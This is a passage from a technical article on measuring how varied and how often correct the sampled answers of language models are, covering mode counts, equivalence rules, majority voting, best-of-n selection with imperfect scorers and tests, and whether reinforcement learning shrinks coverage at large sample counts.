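Drawing more samples added few new solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol on each of 32 problems per domain and level. At Level 3, the model found an average of 1.72 distinct colourings per graph problem, 0.97 routes per MathIR problem, where at least five exist, and 1.34 of about 355 modes in Python. Going from 256 to 512 draws added at most 0.27 modes per graph problem and almost nothing in MathIR at the two harder levels tested. The same increase added 0.6 to 0.7 modes in PantryPlan, so its curve had not levelled off.

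The prompts asked for exactly one answer and gave no reason to vary it, so these results describe what the models do by default. Some of the sameness comes from the wording of the prompts. When the researchers removed a hint about the order of operations from the MathIR prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost 0.9 more distinct solutions per eight correct draws at Levels 2 and 3.

### How training concentrates correct answers

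d'Aliberti and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR methods in each of the five domains. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Python showed the largest change: the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

The concentration comes from training the model on its own samples. A mode that is slightly more common at the start gets reinforced more often and becomes more common still. This happens even though the reward is the same for every correct answer and so doesn't directly favor one mode.

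A simplified model makes this precise. Suppose each mode has its own adjustable score, which determines its probability, and the average training step follows the gradient of the success rate p. If two correct modes have probabilities a and b, the gradient gives

rate of change of log(a/b) ∝ (1 − p)(a − b).

The more common mode's lead grows whenever a and b differ, but more slowly as p approaches 1. If the process continues long enough, all the probability of correct solutions goes to the mode that was more common at the start. A real network does not have a separate score for every mode, so this explains the tendency but not how far it goes in practice. The researchers' training method counters the tendency by storing one example of each mode found and training on the stored examples equally.

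### Rules for deciding that two solutions are the same

ModeBench problems come with a natural rule for naming modes, but most problems do not. If a model writes eight correct programs that add the whole numbers from 1 to n, the number of different solutions depends on the rule used to count them. Suppose three use a for loop, two of them identical and the third with different variable names. One uses a while loop, one calls itself recursively, and one uses Python's built-in sum function. The last two use a formula, written as n(n + 1)/2 in one and (n² + n)/2 in the other.

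| Two programs are the same if they have | Modes found | Estimated PCMD |
|---|---|---|
| the same outputs | 1 | 0.00 |
| the same text | 7 | 0.96 |
| the same syntax tree, ignoring names | 6 | 0.89 |
| the same method (adding up or a formula) | 2 | 0.43 |
| the same method, with recursion as a third | 3 | 0.61 |

Comparing outputs takes little compute and no judgement, but it separates correct solutions only when a problem has several correct outputs. On a benchmark such as AIME, all correct derivations of a problem end in the same answer and count as one mode, so distinct@k equals pass@k. A finer behavioural rule compares the intermediate values that programs compute, but Jangra and Muresan (2026) point out in *DivAlgo* that this works only when those values can be matched up.

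Comparing exact text has the opposite problem, since changing one variable name makes a solution count as new. A syntax tree represents a program as nested operations and can ignore names and spacing. Two programs match if the distance between their trees, meaning the number of edits that turn one into the other, is within a cutoff. But changing a for loop into a while loop alters the tree without changing the algorithm. Narula and colleagues avoided this by writing tree patterns for each algorithm by hand, but Jangra and Muresan note that this limited them to 11 tasks.

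In some fields, experts already have a notion of when two solutions are equivalent. In *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had models turn business problems into mathematical programs for a solver. They count two programs as the same formulation if renaming variables and reordering terms turns one into the other, and they use a language model to make the comparison. In 16 attempts per problem, their trained model SAGE produced 2.33 different designs for the decision variables, compared with 1.94 for DeepSeek-V3. Some of this difference may come from SAGE's higher accuracy, because a model with more correct attempts has more chances to show a new design.

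### Word overlap and embeddings

For written mathematics, researchers often measure how many words two solutions share, or the distance between their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked both measures against human judgement on 80 pairs of correct solutions. In one pair, both solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic but arranged the algebra differently. Both measures rated this pair as more diverse than a pair that used different methods but similar notation.

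Lee and colleagues found two reasons for such errors. Correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text whatever their method, because they restate the question and present the answer in the same format. Paraphrasing also adds differences unrelated to the method. Light rewording was enough to move pairs with the same approach further apart than pairs with different approaches.

These measures are still useful for coarse comparisons. They could usually distinguish solution sets with one approach from those with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three. Scores based on word overlap also level off early. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a study of creative writing, they were close to their maximum once a model judge rated a set 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, while embedding distance kept rising.

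An embedding score can also reward repetition. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of correct solutions by the volume their embeddings span. With a scaling constant η, m identical solutions score log(1 + ηm) and m unrelated ones score m log(1 + η). If η = 1, a thousand copies of one solution score 6.9, about the same as ten unrelated solutions.

The same paper lists pass@16 as one of five measures of diversity, but its results show that pass@16 can track the others poorly. Two reduced versions of the training method reached a pass@16 of 60.7% and 62.8%, but a model judge rated the first as more diverse, with a score of 2.47 against 1.92 for the second.

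### Model judges

A language model can judge whether two solutions use the same approach. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.2, which agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 80%. GPT-5.2 disagreed with the labels on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed, but on 10 of the 16 where they didn't. In this small sample, it was reliable on clear cases but no better than chance on borderline ones.

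Lee and colleagues used this judge to count the different approaches among 16 correct solutions to each problem. Fixing the number of correct solutions removes the effect of accuracy, as PCMD does. Training with GRPO, a common RLVR method, increased coverage but made the correct solutions more alike. Qwen2.5-7B's pass@32 rose from 66.5% to 71.7%, while its average number of approaches fell from 1.96 to 1.76. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, pass@32 rose from 60.3% to 64.4% and the average number of approaches fell from 2.30 to 1.79. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, led to the same conclusions.

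Jangra and Muresan asked six models to judge 100 pairs of programs on a scale from "identical" to "very distinct". The models could usually tell which of two pairs was more similar, but they used different thresholds for counting two programs as different.

The level of detail at which solutions are compared matters just as much. Jangra and Muresan had model judges select 1,000 pairs of human-written programs with different algorithms, then had a model label each program's general paradigm, specific technique and data structure. Only 428 pairs differed in paradigm, while 708 differed in paradigm or technique, and 920 differed in at least one of the three labels. The other 80 pairs had identical labels, even though the judges had selected them for being different.

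Changing the rule for which answers count as different can remove an experimental result. For the Python domain, d'Aliberti and colleagues tried treating a divisor d and its partner n/d as the same answer, so that 2 and 9 counted as one solution for the input 18. Their training method found 0.42 more solutions in eight draws at Level 3 than ordinary RLVR did under the original rule, but this advantage fell to zero under the coarser one. Most of their other results held under similar changes.

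### NoveltyBench and open-ended requests

Requests for a joke or a car recommendation have no fixed set of correct answers. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, treat two responses as different if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot but new character names therefore doesn't count as different. They labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by this rule, trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them, and used it to sort ten responses per request into groups of equivalent responses.

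Out of ten responses, Claude 3 Opus gave an average of 2.0 different ones, GPT-4o 2.9 and Llama 3.2 1B 6.7. Larger models in a family were often less varied than smaller ones, but all of these models are now old. The benchmark's count also includes poor responses, whereas distinct@k counts only correct ones. Llama 3.2 1B gave more different responses than Gemma 2 2B but scored well below it on a separate measure that combines novelty with quality.

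The classifier matched human labels on 79% of the test pairs, and its mistakes can add up. If it had a one-in-five chance of wrongly separating each matching pair, independently of the others, ten equivalent responses would form about two groups on average. The classifier probably recognises near-copies more reliably than that, but a score close to 2 may still overstate how many different responses a model gave.

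### Estimating how many modes remain unseen

A count from a few samples misses rare modes. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the number of species in a forest from limited sightings. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next sighting is of a new species as f/n, where n is the number of sightings so far and f is the number of species seen exactly once.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, apply this to the different meanings among a model's answers to a question. If n answers contain d meanings, f of which appear only once, they start by estimating the total number of meanings as dn/(n − f). Ten answers with four meanings, two of which appear once, give 4 × 10/8 = 5. The formula divides by zero when every answer has a different meaning, so they switch to a measure based on the similarity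 between answers.

The estimate can also miss rare modes completely. In the earlier example with a 95% mode and five rare ones, ten correct samples all come from the common mode 60% of the time. No mode then appears exactly once, so the estimate is one mode instead of six.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) predicts how many new items further sampling would reveal. If the sample is doubled, the basic prediction is the number of items seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on. Predictions beyond a doubling need smoothing because the later terms grow quickly. The researchers asked models for lists of theorems 30,000 times. GPT-3.5 Turbo named 868 valid theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total, at 1,189 compared with 1,064.

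Their predictions were accurate when they used a quarter of the data to predict the rest. But the estimated totals extrapolate to a hundred times as many samples, so the reversal depends on a range they did not test. Theorem names are also much easier to match than solutions. Li and colleagues point out that it is hard to identify automatically which techniques a proof uses.

Such estimates count the kinds of solution a model would eventually produce, which may be far fewer than the valid kinds. After 512 samples from GPT-5.6 Sol on the harder MathIR problems, a species count would suggest that almost no new kinds remained to be found, although each problem has at least four others.

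### When sameness matters

Someone who needs one correct answer loses nothing if all the correct samples are alike. This applies to a competition problem with a single numerical answer, and to a theorem when any valid formal proof will do. Zhang and colleagues consider consistency crucial for medical or legal questions. They also note that one person asked repeatedly for the best car would probably keep giving the same answer, while a group of people would name many cars. Whether a model should behave like the person or the group depends on its use.

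The same distinction affects comparisons between models and people. Jangra and Muresan use program embeddings to estimate the effective number of different algorithms in a set of solutions. Their estimate was 14.3 per problem for human solutions and 4.8 for 50 samples from Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most varied of 24 models. But the human solutions came from many programmers, so the result does not show that one programmer would write more varied solutions than one model.

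Different correct solutions are more useful when they vary in ways that the verifier doesn't check. Two formulations of a scheduling problem can have the same optimum but differ greatly in solving time. On enlarged versions of seven problems, Zhao and colleagues found that correct formulations from SAGE solved faster than those from two other models. A user with several different correct formulations can pick the fastest. But an extra solution can also be worse than the first, and d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that an answer may pass the verifier and still be risky or costly.

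Alternative solutions also help when circumstances change and the most common one stops working. In the six-mode example, four correct samples almost certainly include another solution if the modes are equally likely, but do so only 19% of the time if one mode accounts for 95% of correct samples.

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this by withdrawing an option, such as a colour or an ingredient, after the models had answered. They then checked whether any of four correct answers still worked. Models trained to keep more modes did better than those trained with ordinary RLVR by 20 percentage points on graph colouring and 10 on PantryPlan, but by only 0.1 on MathIR. The training changed other aspects of the models too, so diversity may not account for the whole gain.

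## Coverage compared with best-of-n and majority-vote accuracy

The same n samples per problem give three different scores. Single-sample accuracy, or pass@1, is the average share of samples that are correct. Coverage, or pass@n, is the share of problems with at least one correct sample. Selection accuracy is the share of problems on which a method chooses a correct sample without seeing the answer key. It can be lower than coverage because the method may choose a wrong sample when a correct one is available.

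If a selection method must return one of the samples, its accuracy cannot exceed coverage, because it has no correct answer to choose when every sample is wrong. A method that uses the samples to write a new answer can exceed coverage. Coverage does not set a similar lower limit on accuracy. Picking a sample at random matches single-sample accuracy on average, and a method that favors wrong answers does worse.

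Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Funnel of Thoughts*, measured all three on the same 32 samples per problem from six open reasoning models, including Qwen3-30B-Thinking and QwQ-32B. They selected answers by majority vote, also called self-consistency, which returns the most frequent final answer.

| Benchmarks | Single-sample accuracy | Majority vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60.7% | 75.0% | 83.1% |
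| AMC 2023 and MATH-500 | 93.8% | 96.5% | 99.1% |

On AIME, coverage is 22.4 points above single-sample accuracy, which is the most that any selection method could add. The gap comes entirely from problems that a model solves on some attempts but not others, and it depends only on the success rates, so it measures how inconsistently the models succeed.

Coverage is also 8.1 points above majority-vote accuracy. On that share of problems, a correct answer was among the 32 samples but the vote did not select it. This gap depends on the selection method as well as the model. In *Correct but Unselectable* (2026), a majority vote got 16.7% of 198 GPQA science questions right, while a 32-billion-parameter model acting as judge got 6.6% right from the same pool of samples, and therefore with the same coverage.

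The second gap can also exaggerate what a better method could recover. On a multiple-choice test with four options, 32 random guesses include the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. A large gap on such a test may therefore contain few problems that the model solved rather than guessed.

The name "best-of-k" is also ambiguous. It can refer to selection, where "best" means best according to a scorer, or to coverage, where it means best according to the answer key. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) uses it in the first sense, for returning the candidate with the highest verifier score. Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Majority*, describe pass@k as submitting k responses of which only the best counts, which could also be called best-of-k.

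### Where a majority vote ends up

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The remaining 30% of its answers are also wrong, and all different. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the majority vote settles on the repeated wrong answer. After n samples, that answer leads the correct one by 0.1n votes on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.69n). The average lead equals the standard deviation at 69 samples and grows faster than it after that.

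A second model is also right 30% of the time, but all of its wrong answers are different. The table breaks ties at random.

| Samples | Coverage, both models | Vote, 40% on one wrong answer | Vote, wrong answers all different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The two models have identical coverage at every n, but as n grows, the majority vote becomes always wrong for the first model and always right for the second. Voting accuracy depends on how the errors are spread across wrong answers, which pass@k doesn't measure. The correct answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even if it gets less than half the total. For the first model, voting helps a little at small n, because a few samples are enough to outvote the one-off answers before the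 common wrong answer dominates.

Over a whole benchmark, vote accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this the modal ceiling. They measured it on the MATH log from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct described earlier. With 256 samples per problem, single-sample accuracy was about 0.27 and coverage reached 0.88, but vote accuracy levelled off at 0.45 by about 64 samples. The model's success rate was above one half on 20% of the problems. More than half of the problems the vote solved were therefore ones the model usually gets wrong, where the wrong answers varied enough for the correct answer to be the most common.

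Bay and Yearick suggest that a vote needs roughly as many samples to settle as the problem has effective answers, which was about thirteen for the median problem in this log. That is too few samples when the top two answers are almost equally common. Two samples from the first model above agree one time in four, so it has only four effective answers, but after 100 samples the vote still differs from the eventual winner 11% of the time. The effective number also does not indicate whether the winner will be correct.

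The n stored samples are enough to estimate majority-vote accuracy at a smaller sample size k. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) averages the accuracy over groups of k drawn from those samples, and gives a two-way tie half credit if one of the tied answers is right.

### Selection on MATH with 10,000 samples

Brown and colleagues had already seen selection accuracy level off in experiments with much larger sample sizes. They tried three methods on their Llama-3 samples from GSM8K and MATH: a majority vote, best-of-n with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by reward score. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, but the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The gap between coverage and accuracy therefore grew from 42 points to 57.

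The modal ceiling predicts this result for majority voting. The problems that coverage gains between 100 and 10,000 samples have success rates of around 1% or lower, and a correct answer that appears once in several hundred samples will hardly ever be the most common one. A scorer could in principle still select it, since most of the correct GSM8K solutions that Brown and colleagues checked had valid reasoning, but their reward model mostly failed to do so.

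### How often wrong answers agree

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured the spread of errors directly, as the probability that two wrong samples on the same problem give the same answer. In the worked example, this probability is (0.4/0.7)², or 0.33, for the first model and zero for the second.

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, so the two modes can be compared using the same weights. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem in each mode, from two model sizes on five benchmarks. Wrong answers agreed with each other more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the probability of agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.51. When the analysis was limited to problems on which both modes made at least two errors, the pattern held in all nine comparisons that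 had enough such problems. This check matters because a model gets fewer problems wrong when it reasons, and those problems may differ from the rest.

So reasoning makes voting less effective on the problems a model mostly gets wrong, but it also reduces the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples are correct, from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500 the two effects roughly cancelled, and voting over eight samples instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning. On the other four benchmarks, it removed about 16% of errors with reasoning and 9% without. The balance might differ with 64 samples, since eight is a small number for a vote.

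Althoubi tried to improve majority voting by giving confident samples more weight. Across seven weighting methods, eight models and the five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations beat the plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Only five looked significant before the correction, fewer than the roughly fourteen expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes returned the same result 98.5% of the time, so weighting could rarely make a difference.

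### Best-of-n with a learned scorer

Best-of-n draws n samples and returns the one with the highest score. Its accuracy equals coverage if the scorer is perfect, and single-sample accuracy if the scores are random. For scorers in between, the selected sample's score rises as n grows, so accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among the top-scoring samples. That share can be low even when the scorer is good on average.

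Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some problem, and that out of every 1,000 samples the scorer gives

- a low score to 690, of which 58 are correct;
- a high score to 300, of which 240 are correct;
- a very high score to 10, of which 2 are correct.

This scorer is generally useful, since most of the samples that get a good score are correct. With ten samples, best-of-n returns a correct answer 73% of the time. With a hundred, the chance that at least one sample gets a very high score is 63%, and accuracy falls to 42%. With a thousand, accuracy is 20%, lower than with a single sample.

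Di and colleagues observed this kind of decline on AIME 2024, where best-of-n accuracy tended to fall as n grew. They drew between 100 and 2,000 samples per problem from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and scored them with AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. They also prove that in the worst case, if the scorer's mean squared error is ε², the shortfall from a perfect answer grows at least in proportion to √(nε²) until it reaches a constant.

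Some scorers avoid this failure but add very little. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) scored 32 answers per question with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the probe's choice was right 77.8% of the time and the majority vote 77.1%, while coverage was 87.9%. The probe therefore closed about 6% of the gap between majority-vote accuracy and coverage. On NQ-open, another set of factual questions, the probe was less accurate than the vote, at 45.8% against 49.2%.

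A scorer that works well on one benchmark can do poorly on another. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, tested Weaver, a score that combines many weak verifiers, on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, depending on n, but only about 43% on GPQA. Using a single yes-or-no verdict per answer from a randomly chosen judge model instead gave 46% to 49% on GPQA.

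Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In the same data, a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were marked correct by at least six of eight judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict changed accuracy by no more than 0.3 points on MATH-500, but added 4.8 points on GPQA at n = 64.

### Selecting with imperfect tests

For programs, the usual selection method is to run tests and return a sample that passes. Weak tests inflate coverage, as described earlier. A separate question is what the user receives when coverage counts only truly correct programs but selection relies on weak tests.

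If correct samples always pass, a sample passes with probability s = p + (1 − p)ε, as in the earlier calculation of false passes, where p is the chance that it is truly correct and ε the chance that a wrong one passes. At least one of n samples passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n, and a randomly chosen passing sample is correct with probability p/s. Iyengar's formula for this case is the product of the two:

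selection accuracy = (p/s)[1 − (1 − s)^n].

As the number of samples n grows, coverage on the problem approaches 1, but selection accuracy cannot exceed p/s. The chance of returning a wrong program also rises, approaching 1 − p/s.

The share of returned programs that are wrong doesn't depend on n for a single problem, but across a benchmark it grows with n. This is because easy problems are finished after a few samples, while hard ones keep producing false positives. The next table averages results over two problems with success rates of 0.5 and 0.01, both with ε = 0.05.

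| Samples | Coverage | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 25.5% | 3.7% | 21.8 |
| 4 | 48.8% | 47.0% | 11.3% | 35.7 |
| 10 | 54.7% | 51.4% | 21.5% | 30.0 |
| 100 | 81.7% | 56.0% | 43.9% | 12.1 |

The last column is the net benefit if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good. It peaks at four samples, even if we ignore the compute used for sampling.

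Stroebl and colleagues ran this experiment on HumanEval, using the original tests to select programs and a much larger set of tests to check whether they were correct. When the penalty for a false positive was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. At high enough penalties, the best number was zero. False positives rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only slowly for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that right answers with wrong derivations persisted at every sample size tested.

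"False positive rate" has two meanings, which can rank models in opposite orders. Iyengar uses it for ε, the chance that a wrong program passes. On HumanEval, ε was 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are subtle. Stroebl and colleagues also look at the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is higher for weak models. For example, suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time on a problem and the weak one 10%. With the HumanEval values of ε, about 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. The weak model then can't get above 88% accuracy with any number of samples, which is less than the 90% the strong model reaches with one.

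Tests and scorers can also reject correct work, which matters most when there are few samples. Iyengar examined a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, with a language model rating its patches. With one attempt per issue, the agent fixed 32.5% of the issues if the user accepted every patch. Accepting only patches rated above 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because there was no second attempt to replace a rejected patch.

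### Submitting several candidates

Some tasks allow a few submissions, which puts the score between selection accuracy and coverage. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system for programming contests that drew up to a million programs per problem and submitted at most ten. The paper's measure, 10@k, is the share of problems solved by ten submissions chosen from k samples. Submitting all k samples would give pass@k, so pass@k is again the upper limit.

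AlphaCode first ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement, which removed about 99% of them. No programs survived on roughly one problem in ten. On many others, tens of thousands survived, and many of them were the same program written differently. A second model therefore generated new test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave identical outputs on them. This grouping didn't require the correct outputs, and some of the inputs were invalid. The system then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group.

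Starting with the largest group is a majority vote on behaviour. As in the example with scattered errors, voting works because correct programs tend to behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many ways, as Li and colleagues note. On the validation problems, grouping raised the largest model's solve rate from 16.9% to 21.0% with 1,000 samples, and from 31.8% to 34.2% with a million.

Di and colleagues' Best-of-Majority method also submits k candidates chosen from n samples, but for problems with a final answer. Submitting the k most common answers fails if k wrong answers are all more common than the correct one, and submitting the k highest-scoring answers fails if the scorer overrates rare wrong answers. To guard against both failures, Best-of-Majority groups the samples by answer, discards every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold, and submits the k remaining answers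 with the highest average scores. In the scorer example above, if the eight overrated wrong samples all gave different answers, each answer would make up 0.1% of the samples, so a 1% threshold would remove them all.

Di and colleagues prove that, for a problem with one correct answer and success rate p, the shortfall is at most about √(ε²/(pk)) plus the scorer's error on the correct answer, where ε² is again the scorer's mean squared error. This requires somewhat more than 1/p samples, and drawing more does no harm. No other method can improve on this worst case by more than a constant factor. However, the proof sets the threshold at three quarters of p, which a user doesn't know.

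In the experiments they tried several thresholds. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MATH-500, with 500 samples per problem.

| Method | 1 submission | 3 submissions | 10 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 83.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |
| Most common answers | 86.4% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Best-of-Majority, threshold 0.5% | 86.8% | 89.6% | 90.2% |
| Best-of-Majority, threshold 1.5% | 87.4% | 89.4% | 89.8% |

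With one submission, the best threshold beats the plain vote by one point (five problems), but Di and colleagues compared the thresholds on the test problems themselves. It beats choosing the highest-scoring answer by almost four points. With ten submissions, all the methods are practically equal. The stronger evidence comes from AIME 2024, where Best-of-Majority held roughly steady up to 2,000 samples while best-of-n declined.

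That stability has a drawback at large n, because the method also discards rare correct answers. With 2,000 samples and a threshold of 0.5%, an answer must appear at least ten times to be kept. A problem with a success rate of 0.001 has a pass@2,000 of 0.86, but its correct answer appears about twice on average, so the method will almost always discard it.

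## When two models' coverage curves cross

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) normally raises a model's pass@1. With many samples per problem, however, the base model (the model before RLVR) sometimes has higher coverage, so the coverage curves cross.

Researchers often conclude from such a crossing that RLVR makes a model's samples less diverse and reduces the number of problems it can solve. This follows only if the curves really cross, if lower coverage at large k means less diversity, and if RLVR has this effect in general.

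### The result that started the dispute

The best-known crossings come from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew, in mathematics usually after tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RLVR-trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

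The table shows how the gap developed during GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B. The test set was 821 other problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level math.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps, the trained model solved about seven fewer Omni-MATH problems than the base model at k = 256. Three of the five other RLVR algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried matched the base model or slightly beat it, and all six beat it on MATH-500. So they overstate their case when they write that base models consistently win at large k. By 450 steps, though, the gap on Omni-MATH had grown to about 43 problems. This is 2.2 standard errors even if we treat the two models' results as independent, and a paired comparison would probably make the difference clearer.

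On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. This is consistent with the idea that training only reduces the set of problems a model can solve, but the sample is small. If gains and losses were equally likely, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight. On 51 programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the base model had solved and solved one that the base model had not.

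Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently without adding new ones. As further evidence, they show that a base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions on two AIME problems. In contrast, a distilled model, which learns from solutions written by a stronger model, had higher coverage than its base model at every k they tested.

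Part of their conclusion would hold for any trained model. A base model whose success rate is never exactly zero eventually solves every problem, so any lead over it must shrink towards zero as k grows. Researchers need to test whether the trained model falls behind the base model at a k that someone might actually use.

### Testing whether two curves really cross

Papers usually show a crossing by plotting two curves, sometimes with an error bar at each k. These error bars can hide a real loss. Suppose a base model solves 900 of 1,000 problems at k = 256 and a trained model solves 880. Their separate 95% intervals, about 88.1% to 91.9% and 86.0% to 90.0%, overlap. The plot would look the same whether the trained model lost 25 problems and gained 5 or lost 70 and gained 50. In the first case, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.1 to −0.9 points, which is a clear loss. In the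 second, it runs from −4.1 to +0.1, so the loss could be chance.

Separate error bars can also suggest a crossing that isn't there. Checking 256 values of k for one where the base model is significantly ahead gives many chances for a false positive. Dividing the significance level by 256 overcorrects, because the estimates at neighbouring values of k come from the same samples and are almost perfectly correlated.

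In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) solves both issues by testing the whole difference curve at once. The method computes each problem's difference in pass@k at every k and subtracts the average curve. It then multiplies each problem's resulting curve by a random number drawn from a normal distribution, using the same number at every k to preserve the correlation across k, and averages the results. Over 4,000 repetitions of this random step, the typical size of the largest deviation sets the width of a band that covers the whole true curve 95% of the time. A crossing counts as supported only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at some larger k.

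Yang applied this to nine public RLVR models, using 1,000 problems and limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. The plotted curves crossed in six of the nine comparisons, including four with models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. Only one of the six, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, met the criterion. Its band dropped below zero only from k = 114, and by less than 0.1 points. The result was no longer significant after a correction for testing several models. Nine independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 37% of the time if no curves truly crossed.

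Most of these tests had little chance of detecting a small loss, so their failure to find one doesn't show that the curves don't cross. For one of the six models, Yang estimated a 21% chance of detecting a loss of the observed size and calculated that a reliable test would need about 8,000 problems. Adding samples per problem helps much less than adding problems. With about a million samples in total and a stricter 1% significance level, Yang's simulations detected a loss 88% of the time with 4,000 problems, but only 49% of the time with 1,000 problems and four times as many samples on each.

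### How token limits create and hide crossings

In most of Yang's comparisons, the base model hit the token limit more often than the trained one. Since cut-off answers count as failures, a tight limit made training look more effective than it was. The table compares DeepScaleR-1.5B, an RLVR model, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems.

| Token limit | Base answers cut off | DeepScaleR answers cut off | DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k tested |
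|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) |

The curves do not cross at the lowest token limit. They appear to cross at 16,000 tokens, but only the crossing at 32,000 met Yang's criterion. Raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 also removes more than half of the trained model's lead at k = 1, because the base model then has enough tokens to finish its answers.

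A short token limit can also put trained models at a disadvantage. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, half of the base model's answers hit the limit, compared with 61% to 82% of those from two RLVR models. Both trained models had significantly lower coverage than the base model at every k up to 64. With 8,000 tokens, both had a higher pass@1 than the base model, and neither had significantly lower coverage at any k.

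To reduce the limit's influence, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data and allowed 32,768 tokens per answer. Each model had 128 attempts per problem.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 | Lead at k = 128 | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes, first loss between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes, first loss between k = 12 and 63 |
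| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

The curves cross, but not for every model. The 7-billion-parameter models may have avoided a loss because of their size, their starting point or the way their developers trained them, but four models are too few to tell which.

### Problems that collapse onto one wrong answer

With 128 samples per problem, the pass@128 estimate for a problem is 1 if any sample succeeded and 0 otherwise, so the loss at k = 128 is the number of problems lost minus the number gained. DeepScaleR and ProRL each lost 33 of the 1,060 problems, about 3%, and gained 12 and 11 respectively.

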